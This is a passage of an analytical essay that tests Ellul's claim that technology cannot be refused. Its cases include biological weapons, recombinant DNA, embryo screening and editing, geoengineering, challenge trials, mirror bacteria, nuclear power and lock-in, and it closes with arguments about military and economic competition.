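The Soviet leaders may have thought the Americans were cheating too. American agencies had been feeding them false information about US weapons research, and after Nixon's announcement a double agent told them that the United States was secretly continuing its program. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the standard book that Leitenberg wrote with Raymond Zilinskas, says this may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. After interviewing former Soviet officials,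 Leitenberg concluded that the false information made no difference to the decision. The Americans had in fact stopped, but they had no means of proving it.

Western governments learned the scale of the programme from a defector, the director of one of its main institutes, who reached Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials raised it with Moscow up to fifteen times in the next two years. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but left the officials who ran it in their posts. Russia agreed that year to open its military laboratories, then dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, so nobody outside Russia can say whether or when the programme ended.

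The treaty now binds 189 countries and still has no independent inspectors, as Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. Its members have spent four years discussing how to strengthen it. After their August session, they had five negotiating days left to agree on recommendations for a 2027 review conference, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Verification is on the agenda, but most of the progress in August was on a process for reviewing new science.

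The United States did give up biological weapons, but Nixon's reasons were largely military. The weapons had done well in large trials in the 1960s. However, his advisers argued that nuclear weapons already deterred attack, that germs were hard to control in war, and that a cheap means of mass killing would mainly help America's weaker enemies. The efficiency reply therefore explains much of the decision.

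Ellul's theory has more trouble explaining the American response after 1989. The Americans learned that their main rival, the Soviet Union, had cheated on an enormous scale for almost two decades, but they did not restart their own programme. Competitive pressure should have been strongest then, although the Soviet Union was collapsing and the United States still had its nuclear weapons. The refusal has now lasted 57 years. The only known breach was small. A Senate inquiry found in 1975 that the CIA had kept some toxins against orders. Displacement is a partial objection, because the treaty allows research on defence against germs and the United States has done a great deal of it.

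The Soviet Union refused nothing. It signed the treaty and behaved as Ellul would have predicted.

### The pause of 1974

While the Soviet programme was starting to use molecular genetics, some of the biologists who had invented its methods decided they were moving too fast. In July 1974 a group led by the American biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023) describes the letter as the first of its kind in the history of science. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. No one inspected them, but few laboratories could do the work, and most of the people in them knew each other.

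In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most research on recombinant DNA could resume under precautions matched to the risk, and kept a few experiments off limits. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. American funders turned the agreement into formal rules in 1976 and relaxed most of them within a few years, after the work proved safer than feared. By 1982 diabetics could buy insulin made by modified bacteria.

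A pause like this doesn't count as a refusal, because the scientists wanted to do the experiments and asked only for time to make them safe. The pause lasted seven months. The rules probably helped the field grow, because they reassured the public and headed off stricter laws. Ellul could fairly treat Asilomar as another example of people answering a technical problem with more technique.

The pause does count against one part of his argument. Laboratories stopped even though each risked losing a discovery to one that didn't. Researchers under competitive pressure can evidently hold back together for a short time, at least when there are few of them and they expect to start again soon.

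### Testart's moratorium

Ellul himself supported a moratorium on genetic engineering. In a footnote to *The Technological Bluff*, he told readers to heed the biologist Jacques Testart, who had warned of its great risks and called for limits and a moratorium. (The footnote dates the warning to September 1980, apparently a slip for 1986.) Ellul used the term loosely, to include in vitro fertilisation (IVF), cloning and surrogate motherhood. He called genetic engineering the most flagrant example of modern unreason, and wrote that he might have given it the whole book if he had known the field better.

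According to the foreword to the same book, it is too late to change the course of technique, and opposing it is as absurd as opposing an avalanche. A moratorium is consistent with this view only if, as in the whole-system reply, people can stop one line of research but not technique as a whole.

Testart, who helped produce France's first IVF baby in 1982, announced in September 1986 that he would stop competing to extend the method. Gen-ethischer Informationsdienst's *Vor 30 Jahren* (2017), which reprints a report from the time, explains that he still approved of IVF for infertile couples. He feared that within ten years everyone would demand it in order to choose a child's sex or screen embryos for inherited disease. He called his decision "scientific suicide" and expected to be alone. Journalists and philosophers were interested, but no scientist from Britain or Australia, the leading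 countries in the field, responded.

The French authorities were more receptive. That December the national ethics committee (CCNE) recommended a three-year moratorium on research into genetic tests for embryos before transfer to the womb. In its *Avis relatif aux recherches et utilisation des embryons humains in vitro* (1986), the committee argued that sorting embryos might make eugenics seem normal, that couples could already have reliable tests during pregnancy, and that the new methods barely worked in animals. It admitted that a test during pregnancy could lead to an abortion, but thought the difficulty of that decision protected people from the temptation to sort embryos. Richardson reported in *Experts Shape French Bioethics Policy* that the government imposed a three-year ban in the country's leading research centres.

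Doctors in Britain carried on, and the first babies from tested embryos were born there in 1990. The French parliament allowed the tests under strict conditions in 1994. The first French baby from a tested embryo was born in 2000, according to Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French activist website. The doctor was René Frydman, who had worked with Testart on the baby born in 1982.

France's moratorium was therefore a delay, and the displacement reply fits it well. Testart's own refusal was genuine and lasted, although he continued some IVF research and helped to introduce a method of injecting a single sperm into an egg. The introduction of this method is a good example of automatism. At a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the chair remarked that legislators had never debated it, because doctors were already trying it when parliament wrote the first bioethics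 laws. In 2018 Testart told the Assemblée nationale that embryo selection was a new eugenics, "benevolent and consensual".

### Cloned and edited children

The French committee also wanted a ban on research aimed at changing genes that children would inherit. Most governments that have considered such a ban have agreed, and they have taken much the same view of cloning people.

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned reproductive cloning, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly condemned human cloning in a non-binding declaration. Some biologists thought the reaction was excessive. Revel complained in *An Outright, Upfront Condemnation Of Cloning Research Is Premature* that biology had become a convenient target for moralists and politicians. A religious sect claimed in 2002 to have cloned a baby but never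 produced any evidence.

Chinese scientists cloned two monkeys in 2017, so the method could probably be made to work in people after many failed pregnancies. But few people want a cloned child, and infertile couples have other ways to become parents. Human cloning meets the criteria of workability and duration fairly well but fails the criterion of benefit.

Editing embryos has more obvious uses, since it might spare a child an inherited disease. In April 2015 a group of prominent biologists and ethicists called for a worldwide moratorium on genetic changes that pass to later generations, as Hurlbut (2015) describes in *Limits of Responsibility*. Three and a half years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists were shocked, according to Foong (2025). A third child followed,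 and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

Ellul wrote in *The Technological Bluff* that scientists were "universally untouchable" and asked who would ever dare accuse one. Other scientists accused He Jiankui within hours of the news. But nobody had stopped him in time, although several American scientists knew of his plans. The world found out because a journalist discovered the registration of his trial and He Jiankui then posted videos about the twins. A doctor who did not want fame could probably keep such a birth secret for years.

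In March 2019 scientists and ethicists from several countries called for another moratorium. It covered the creation of edited children but not laboratory research or treatments that change only the patient's own body, as Getz and Dellaire (2019) explain in *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*. Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of the inventors of CRISPR, signed the call. Her co-inventor Jennifer Doudna did not, and said it was "a bit late" for a moratorium (Reints 2019). The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, wanted no further attempts until there had been a broad public debate and research had made the risks much clearer. These are conditions for going ahead one day, so many supporters of the moratorium are asking for a delay.

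Governments have been firmer. A 2020 survey led by Françoise Baylis found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions. It found no country that expressly allowed this. The United States has no outright ban, but Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to do it.

In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium on creating gene-edited babies. Gizmodo's *When Will Genetically Modifying Our Children Go Mainstream?* reports that they cited serious safety concerns and suggested stronger regulation. They have an interest in a moratorium because a scandal over edited babies could damage the treatments their members sell to patients.

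American start-ups were moving the other way. Preventive, a San Francisco company, raised about $30 million in 2025 to study embryo editing, from backers including OpenAI's head, Sam Altman. It promised to do only laboratory work until the method proved safe, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had considered working in the United Arab Emirates, where the rules are looser. Neither Preventive nor any competitor appears to have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

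Prospective parents have lost little through the refusal so far. Knoepfler (2018) argued in *We need a temporary moratorium on using gene editing to create babies* that screening embryos already does nearly everything editing could do, and does it safely. Screening is the technique Testart wanted to stop, and in 1986 the French committee argued against it on similar grounds, saying that tests in pregnancy made it unnecessary. In both cases the older technique made the newer one easier to refuse, but the French refusal of screening lasted only a few years.

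Screening only lets a couple choose among the embryos they have. If companies learn to edit many genes safely, they will be able to offer parents more than that, and the temptation will be much stronger. Until then, heritable editing is a partial counterexample to the theory, because it has worked at least crudely and many of the objections to it are moral rather than technical. But the safety objection could disappear, and one scientist has already broken the rule.

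### Dimming the sun

The best-known kind of solar geoengineering would put reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. Volcanoes do this naturally, and after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the world was about half a degree cooler for a year or more. The idea therefore works in principle, and it would be cheap for what it might achieve, but nobody knows enough about the side effects.

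Two prominent experiments were cancelled after campaigners objected. SPICE, a British project, planned in 2011 to spray water from a long hose held up by a balloon. Its organisers postponed the test within weeks of announcing it, and more than 50 campaign groups signed a letter against it. The scientists cancelled it the next year, mainly because some of the engineers had applied for a patent on the equipment, which created a conflict of interest. Protest seems to have mattered more to SCoPEx, a Harvard project that planned to test-fly its equipment in northern Sweden without releasing any particles. In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected that the research risked catastrophe and would weaken efforts to cut emissions. A Harvard advisory committee put the flight on hold the next month, and the university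 ended the project in 2024.

Scientists once avoided studying geoengineering. Korzekwa, drawing on Heninger's case study, reports that the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in the two years after the climate scientist Paul Crutzen wrote about it in 2006. There were very few papers to begin with, but the rise shows how much a taboo in a small field can depend on a few respected people. Since then, scientists have freely studied geoengineering with computers but have done hardly any outdoor research.

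Korzekwa also finds the opponents' argument circular, because they cite the lack of evidence on safety and then block the research that would provide it. He has a point, but small experiments would have provided only part of that evidence, since spraying water from a balloon can't show how a global programme would affect the monsoon.

No treaty or general ban enforces this refusal, so anyone able to launch a balloon can ignore it. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, began releasing sulphur in Mexico in 2022 and sells "cooling credits" to fund the releases. Its early flights each carried less than ten grams, about as much as an airliner emits in six seconds. Mexico's government responded by announcing a ban. Stardust, an American-Israeli company with much larger ambitions, raised $60 million in 2025. That year, a British government agency committed about £57 million to research that includes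 a few small outdoor experiments. Florida also followed Tennessee in banning geoengineering outright. Satellites would detect any programme large enough to cool the planet, but small releases can easily go unnoticed.

Universities gave up only the outdoor experiments, and their reasons had little to do with efficiency. As Korzekwa notes, it isn't surprising that nobody has used geoengineering so far, since the damage from warming is still fairly low and the particles would act within months or a few years. A government can therefore wait and still use it later. The new money for companies and state research suggests that the work is already moving elsewhere, so this refusal does badly on both duration and displacement.

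### Infecting volunteers

In a human challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine protects them. An ordinary trial has to wait until enough people catch the disease by chance. Ellul counted methods as well as machines as technique, so his theory ought to apply to a faster way of testing vaccines during a pandemic.

Tens of thousands of people offered to take part in such trials for covid in 2020, but the first began only in March 2021, after regulators had approved several vaccines. In it, British researchers gave the virus to 36 healthy young adults but did not test a vaccine. Korzekwa, again drawing on Heninger, thinks earlier trials might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives.

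No law prohibited these trials, but ethics boards and regulators have to approve medical research, and they were reluctant to let doctors infect people with a disease that had no cure and unknown long-term effects. Ethics boards exist partly because of past scandals, above all the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Korzekwa adds that people blame regulators for the harm they permit but seldom for the benefits they delay. The vaccine companies had little reason to push for the trials, and a company that defied the rules might not have survived. Compliance is easy to check because a vaccine maker has to show regulators how it got its results.

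Challenge trials also faced practical objections. Preparing a standard dose of the virus took months, and researchers would have learned little from healthy young volunteers about the old, who were in most danger. Ordinary trials finished quickly because Covid was spreading so fast, and Pfizer had its main result about fifteen weeks after its large trial began. The likely gain from challenge trials was therefore smaller than it seemed in the spring of 2020, though the boards could not have known that at the time.

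In 2020 health authorities decided against using challenge trials, mostly on ethical grounds, although the method was usable and the temptation was about as strong as it could be. This refusal contradicts automatism, but it lasted only about a year, and ordinary trials did the same job more slowly. Doctors have not given up the method in general either. Korzekwa counts at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018.

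### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and spread without natural enemies. They asked researchers not to create one and funders not to pay for the work.

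Some of the 38 had an interest in going ahead. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been trying to build a mirror cell and stopped. Scientists discussed the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO committee recommended a global moratorium. For now, the restraint depends mainly on agreement among scientists and funders. Compliance is easy to monitor while few laboratories have the necessary skills, but it will become harder to monitor if the skills become common.

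This refusal came at the earliest stage of a technology's development, so it is the hardest to judge. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so it is only expected to be workable. Their reason for refusing was plainly not efficiency. But the refusal has lasted only two years, and there has been hardly any temptation to break it because nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium. The benefit is also small, because the most promising use is in long-lasting drugs, and chemists can make the mirror-image molecules for these without a living cell.

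The scientists wanted research on mirror-image drugs to continue. That work may be the most likely source of temptation to build a mirror cell, because some tools that would make the drugs cheaper would also help someone trying to build the cell, and researchers disagree on where to stop.

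## Are technologies refused only when they are already inefficient?

Biologists lose little by not building a mirror bacterium, and a sceptic could say much the same about most lasting refusals. Germany replaced its reactors with coal and wind power, airlines flew subsonic jets over land, and vaccine makers ran ordinary trials. If people refuse only what they can easily do without, these cases are no evidence that they could refuse something they badly wanted.

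*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the boldest recent version of this argument. Its authors run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and the essay ends by recruiting software engineers, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They argue that a technology is easy to constrain when a substitute works about as well and costs little more, as with nuclear power. They consider nuclear weapons a better test, because nothing else is as powerful, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. They also cite restrictions that failed. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, then gave up within five years as the software spread online. Human cloning seems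 to them a real exception, but they think it would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so a single generation without it is weak evidence against their argument.

Unlike Ellul in his strongest rule, Barnett and colleagues concede that people do forgo usable devices. They claim only that nobody can forgo a technology with quick and overwhelming advantages.

Nuclear weapons, the favourite test of the theory's critics, support their case less than they seem to. Governments have started or considered more than 30 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs around 1990. But many of the governments that stopped had American protection, which partly substitutes for having their own weapons, and no great power has given up its arsenal.

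Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that the whole position is unfalsifiable, because its supporters judge how useful a technology is by whether anyone developed it. The objection is fair when they judge after the fact. In the early 1970s the US government's nuclear agency expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, and few people then would have called nuclear power easy to replace. It came to seem replaceable after utilities had stopped ordering reactors. Barnett and colleagues could escape the objection by naming in advance the technologies that nobody will be able to refuse. They have done so for one technology, AI that can do whole jobs without human help.

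### Refusals and failures on the same list

Maas, the legal scholar who wrote *Paths Untaken* for Verfassungsblog, has collected about 160 possible cases of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned, many of which he says need much more investigation. When Maas posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gietelink Oldenziel praised the range of examples but wanted to know which technologies people had dropped for cultural or political reasons and which for technical, economic or military ones. He found it deeply implausible that the early electric car declined partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, as the essay had suggested. He suspected that the batteries were to blame, which improved about fivefold in energy density between 1990 and 2020 alone.

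The batteries were probably not the whole reason either. Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, studied more than 36,000 American car models and found that the slow spread of electricity grids strongly influenced which kind of car manufacturers built. Their Scientific American article, *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, adds that electric cars of the 1910s averaged about 90 miles on a charge and were not expensive for their performance. They estimate that grids built 15 or 20 years earlier would have tipped the balance towards electric cars, especially in cities. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, reports a simulated market share of 68 to 79 per cent with a twenty-year head start, a narrow range for a counterfactual estimate.

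Gietelink Oldenziel's general complaint still holds, because nobody decided to do without electric cars. Manufacturers chose petrol one by one, under the conditions of about 1900, and by the 1910s the industry was committed to it. The electric car therefore doesn't belong on a list of refusals, although it may have been a good technology.

### Efficient for whom?

Suppose a chemical process earns a company 10 million dollars a year and does 15 million dollars' worth of damage to people downstream. If the government bans the process, society is 5 million better off a year, though the company loses 10 million. An economist would call the process privately efficient but socially inefficient. A sceptic who says that it stopped "because it was inefficient" means socially inefficient, but the company was judging by its own profit and would have continued without the ban.

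Most people who wanted a ban of this kind gained from it, so it is poor evidence that people will give up a technology that benefits them. It is much better evidence that people can stop a maker who wants to go ahead, which restraining a dangerous technology usually requires.

The government could instead charge the maker 15 million for the damage. The process would then lose 5 million a year, so the maker would close it. The closure would look like a commercial failure, even though the same people had stopped the process for the same reason. American reactor safety rules worked partly in this way, so it is hard to say how much of the cost they added reflected a refusal of the technology.

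Germany's reactors were the opposite case, because people outside the industry gained from them. Most of the cost that Jarvis and colleagues attributed to closing them fell on people who breathed the resulting pollution or will live in a warmer climate. The power companies therefore had far less reason to resist the closures than if they had borne the full cost themselves.

The sceptic's claim that technologies are refused only when they are already inefficient cannot be false if "efficiency" covers everything anyone values, including quiet nights and close congregations. Ellul's efficiency reply has the same weakness. The claim can be tested if efficiency means output per unit of cost, and Austria's refusal to use its finished reactor then counts against it.

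### How refusal can make a technology inefficient

Even the narrow definition can mislead if someone measures the cost long after the refusal. Many products get cheaper as their makers gain experience, often by a fairly steady percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If the price falls by 20 per cent with each doubling, then after *n* doublings it is 0.8ⁿ times the starting price.

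Suppose two equally promising technologies both start at a price of 100. A country allows one five doublings, which lower its price to 33 (0.8⁵ = 0.33), but stops the other after one doubling, when its price is still 80. Anyone who compares them later will find that the refused technology costs almost two and a half times as much, and may conclude that people were sensible to drop it.

If an established rival sells for 60, neither newcomer can compete at first. The permitted one undercuts the rival on its third doubling, when its price falls to 51, provided that somebody is willing to buy it at a loss until then. The refused one never reaches that price, and its backers' losses look like the reason it ended.

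Economists call this reverse causation, because the refusal causes the high cost instead of the other way round. Korzekwa's argument about reactor builders with too few orders is an example. In his AI Impacts post, now titled *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, he adds that reactors at first got cheaper with experience in the usual way, and that from about 1970 regulation and protest also discouraged small experiments with the design.

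A refusal can have this effect only if the refuser is a large part of the market. Austria's ban made no difference to the world price of reactors. Experience also can't close every gap. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur mentions supersonic aircraft as a technology that improved rapidly once they were flying, but experience does not remove most of the drag on an aircraft at twice the speed of sound. Even if each doubling of Concorde's fleet of 14 had cut its fuel use by 20 per cent, closing the fivefold gap with a later jumbo jet would have taken just over seven doublings, or a fleet of roughly 2,000.

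### Lock-in and its critics

A brief refusal can have lasting effects if technologies improve with use. Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed how an economy can get stuck with the worse of two technologies even though everyone chooses sensibly. Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces Arthur's figures. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten people who have adopted it. Technology B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. The first user picks A, which makes A a little better for the next user, who picks it too. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19. B would have been worth 31 after the same number of adoptions, but it is still worth 4 because nobody has adopted it.

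Slightly more than 20 early users of B would have reversed the outcome, because B would then have been worth more than 10, the value of an untried A. A ban on B therefore has to last only while the first few people choose, and B will still look like a bad choice after the government lifts it.

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In the economic historian Paul David's account, typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on it first, so offices bought QWERTY machines and more people learned to use them. The supposedly faster Dvorak layout of the 1930s never caught on. But Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that it was close to the best possible layout for its first machine, in which neighbouring type bars tended to jam. They cite a count in which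 typing a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain would have brought neighbouring bars together 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak. This is a good explanation of why the inventors chose QWERTY, but a weaker one of why typists kept it on machines that could not jam.

Railway gauge is a firmer example. According to Puffert, the most common distance between the rails, 4 feet 8½ inches, comes from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. Most engineers have preferred a wider gauge, but each new line copied its neighbours so that trains could run from one line to another. This is also a difficulty for Ellul, who expected the one best means to win.

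Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, also object to the theory in general. They argue that if people can see that B will be better in the end, B's owner can sell it below cost to the first users and recover the money later. They accept that people sometimes regret a choice because they could not have foreseen how it would turn out, or because it would cost too much to undo, but they deny that anyone has shown a private market stuck with an inferior technology that could have been replaced at a profit. Puffert replies that people can seldom foresee how well a new technology will turn out, so selling below cost often isn't an available remedy.

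A ban removes the remedy, because an owner can't offer discounts on something that is illegal to sell. Liebowitz and Margolis write that less is known about lock-in outside markets. Their criticism considerably weakens the story about keyboards, but it has much less force against the idea that a government's refusal can make a technology look worse than it was.

### How much did the refusers give up?

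*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives only order-of-magnitude estimates of the value of some refusals, and each estimate depends on a doubtful assumption.

| Technology | Value forgone, according to AI Impacts | Most doubtful assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | It would prevent most climate damage, with modest side effects |
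| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | New reactors would be far cheaper under other rules |
| Challenge trials for covid vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Factories could have supplied the doses sooner too |

AI Impacts weighed geoengineering's direct cost of $1–10 billion a year against the benefit of avoiding most of the expected damage from global warming. It allowed up to about $100 billion a year for side effects such as weaker solar power and possibly smaller harvests. It calls the risks much smaller than those of letting the climate change, but also says that nobody has done enough research to know that they are small. Both statements could be true, but the first needs the missing research to support it.

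The same page breaks the gain down by who would receive it. A large country acting alone would gain about $10 billion a year, at most a hundredth of the global figure. A coastal city could protect itself with sea walls for the same money or less, and an oil company would barely cover its costs. Only a body acting for the whole world would have the full trillions as an incentive, and no such body has the power to act.

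AI Impacts estimated that new nuclear reactors would save the United States about $16 billion a year compared with coal. It assumed that they would supply a fifth of the country's electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, and save $20 on each megawatt-hour. The $20 is a rough choice between sources that disagree. One calculation behind it starts from a cost of $150 per megawatt-hour for American nuclear power, 80 per cent of which is construction. At South Korean construction prices, which are a quarter of American ones, the total would fall to $60.

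The investment bank that supplied the figure of $150 put coal at $70 to $160, so the yearly saving could be between $8 billion and $80 billion. Natural gas is the more realistic comparison for a new American power station. At $40 to $70 for gas, the result ranges from a yearly loss of $16 billion to a gain of $8 billion.

The estimate of 20,000 deaths a year is probably too high for America today. AI Impacts got it by multiplying the same amount of electricity by 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of coal power. In 2023 Lucas Henneman and colleagues estimated in *Science* that fine particles from American coal plants had killed tens of thousands of people a year in the early 2000s but only about 1,600 in 2020, when coal still supplied nearly a fifth of the country's electricity. By then the plants had better filters, and many of the dirtiest had closed. The Italian figure, €1.8 billion a year, has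 an even weaker basis, because it is a claim by a government that wanted to build reactors.

Korzekwa's biggest reason for doubt is that nobody knows who could have captured all this value. He can't say whether the temptation in these cases was nearer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. For instance, a vaccine that arrived two months earlier would have saved many lives, but its maker might have earned little extra, because demand was not changing that quickly. The sceptic's claim that "little is lost" is therefore wrong about society, but it may be right about the people who could have gone ahead.

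### Which came first, the refusal or the poor economics?

If people refuse only inefficient technologies, a technology should already be uneconomic when they refuse it. In the best-known cases, the technology often became uneconomic only later or not at all.

| Case | Expected benefit when refused | Stated reason | When the economics were poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television among the Amish | Entertainment at home | Effect on family and church | Never |
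| American biological weapons, 1969 | Little beyond what nuclear weapons gave | Effects that nobody could predict or control | Before |
| American supersonic airliner, 1971 | Doubtful | Cost, noise and pollution | Before |
| Ban on supersonic flight over land, 1973 | Hours off each long flight | Sonic booms | Before (fuel) and after (lost routes) |
| Austria's reactor, 1978 | Over a tenth of the country's electricity | Safety and waste | Never, for a plant already built |
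| Modified crops in the EU, from 1998 | Modest savings for some farmers | Doubts about health and the environment | Partly after, as companies stopped developing crops for Europe |
| Modified aubergine in India, 2010 | Bigger harvests and less spraying | Doubts about safety, public opposition | Not so far |
| Germany's reactors, 2011 | Cheap power from 17 working reactors | Risk of an accident | Before for new reactors, never for most working ones |
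| Outdoor geoengineering tests, 2012–2024 | Knowledge about a cheap way to cool the Earth | Risk, and less effort to cut emissions | Unknown |
| Covid challenge trials, 2020 | Vaccines perhaps a month sooner | Ethics of infecting volunteers | After, as ordinary trials finished quickly |

Poor economics clearly preceded the refusal in only two of the ten cases, the weapons and the American airliner. Ellul's own exception, the airliner, is therefore one of the cases that the efficiency reply explains best.

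The claim that the refusers lost little is harder to dismiss. The German phase-out cost $12 billion a year, about 0.3 per cent of national income. Austria could afford to waste a power station. None of these countries gave up anything that its survival or a large part of its income depended on.

### The cases that nobody recorded

Lists of abandoned technologies include only refusals that attracted attention, so they miss most ordinary failures, which leave at most a forgotten patent. This makes refusals on principle look more common than they are. AI Impacts deliberately looked for cases with large incentives, but some of its candidates still awaiting investigation, which include airships and nuclear explosives for construction, may turn out to have been poor ideas that people dropped for good commercial reasons.

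Other gaps in the record have the opposite effect. A historian who finds a secret memo rejecting a proposed weapon may assume that the weapon would never have worked. Refusals that did not last are also easy to overlook, and leaving them out makes refusal seem more durable than it is. Brazil's modified soya, for example, now looks like a simple case of adoption.

The estimated values are also distorted, because forecasts for a technology are never tested against results if people refuse it. If Britain and France had cancelled Concorde before it flew, people might now include the manufacturer's forecast of 200 or more sales in the cost of refusing it.

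## What did the lasting refusals have in common?

Lasting refusals need explaining because there is a good argument that competition should gradually eliminate them. The political scientist Allan Dafoe made this argument in 2015 and called it "military–economic adaptationism". He argued that people can choose whatever technology they like, but groups that choose weaker technologies tend to lose land, customers or allies to groups that choose stronger ones. Some groups disappear, while others foresee the danger and copy their rivals. After a few centuries the stronger technologies are nearly everywhere, and it looks as if nobody ever had a choice.

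Dafoe used this to explain why scholars disagree about whether people control technology. Those who study one invention over a few years find engineers and officials who argue and choose. Those who study whole civilisations find trends that hardly seem to depend on anyone. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Dafoe compared the second group to someone who notices that the tides follow the Moon but has never heard of gravity. The pattern is real, and only the mechanism is missing. In his view technology merely opens a door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". (Dafoe now works on safety and governance at Google DeepMind, which is itself in a competitive business.)

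Some arithmetic shows how strong the pressure could be. Suppose two countries' economies start the same size, and one grows by 3 per cent a year while the other grows by 2 per cent because the country refuses a useful technology. After 30 years the first economy is 2.43 times its original size and the second 1.81 times, so the second is about three quarters the size of the first. After a century it is just over a third the size.

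But the loss compounds only if the refusal lowers the growth rate year after year. Germany's nuclear phase-out cost about 0.3 per cent of national income, and a country that forgoes that share every year is still only 0.3 per cent poorer after 30 years. A loss that small would take a very long time to hurt the country in competition with others, if it ever did.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. He tells the older version of the story, in which the Japanese forgot how to make guns, but his argument needs only that the freeze on gun design ended when stronger rivals arrived, which it did. His interviewer added that the sea gave the Japanese time that a people on the Asian steppe would not have had. Dafoe also says that British towns kept their own small power systems, which suited local democracy, until the cost became too high in the Second World War. This example is weaker, because Parliament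 had already ordered a national grid in 1926.

Dafoe also grants that military competition has declined a good deal. He thinks it still has an effect, because leaders who fear falling behind will act before anyone attacks them. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a leader who wants a technology for prestige will also cite national security.

### Does competition speed up adoption?

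In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad tested the related idea that countries adopt technology faster when power is spread more evenly among states. They reasoned that governments usually have domestic reasons to protect old industries, but set those reasons aside when they fear foreign rivals.

The data cover twenty important technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. For each country and year, Milner and Solstad calculated the growth in the amount of each technology per person. They stopped counting a technology once it was out of date, so that people who gave up telegrams for telephones would not look like refusers.

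They used a standard index to measure how concentrated power was among states. Each state's share of power, *s*, is the average of its shares of the world's population, city population, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel, and energy use. With *n* states, concentration is √((Σ*s*² − 1/*n*) ÷ (1 − 1/*n*)). This equals 0 when all states are equally strong and 1 when one state has all the power. It ranged from 0.22 to 0.42 over the two centuries.

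Adoption ran at 4.26 per cent a year when concentration was average (0.28) and at 5.6 per cent when it was one standard deviation lower (0.24). The effect was about a fifth larger when televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign enemy, were excluded. Earlier changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way round.

For more than 25 years the Swedish parliament turned down proposals to fund railways, and private attempts failed too. After the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, supporters began to compare railways to fortifications, and parliament soon agreed to pay for them. By the early 1870s railways took almost 15 per cent of government revenue.

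The statistical result is less secure than the sample of more than 80,000 observations suggests. Every country has the same concentration figure in a given year, so there are only 188 values, and they change slowly. Anything else that changed slowly across the world, such as trade or the supply of credit, could have affected both concentration and adoption. Milner and Solstad repeated the analysis with one observation per year and added several controls, which makes this explanation less likely but can't rule it out.

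Even if the result is right, it concerns the speed of adoption, which by their estimate would still be about 2.9 per cent a year when concentration was one standard deviation above average. The world took up all twenty technologies, so the study can't show whether weak competition lets people refuse a technology for good.

One of Milner and Solstad's premises counts against Ellul's view that adoption is automatic. They treat it as settled that new technology is disruptive and that people who stand to lose from it routinely get governments to block it. They cite an estimate that such lobbying accounts for half of the variation in how technologies spread.

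### Four comparisons of cases

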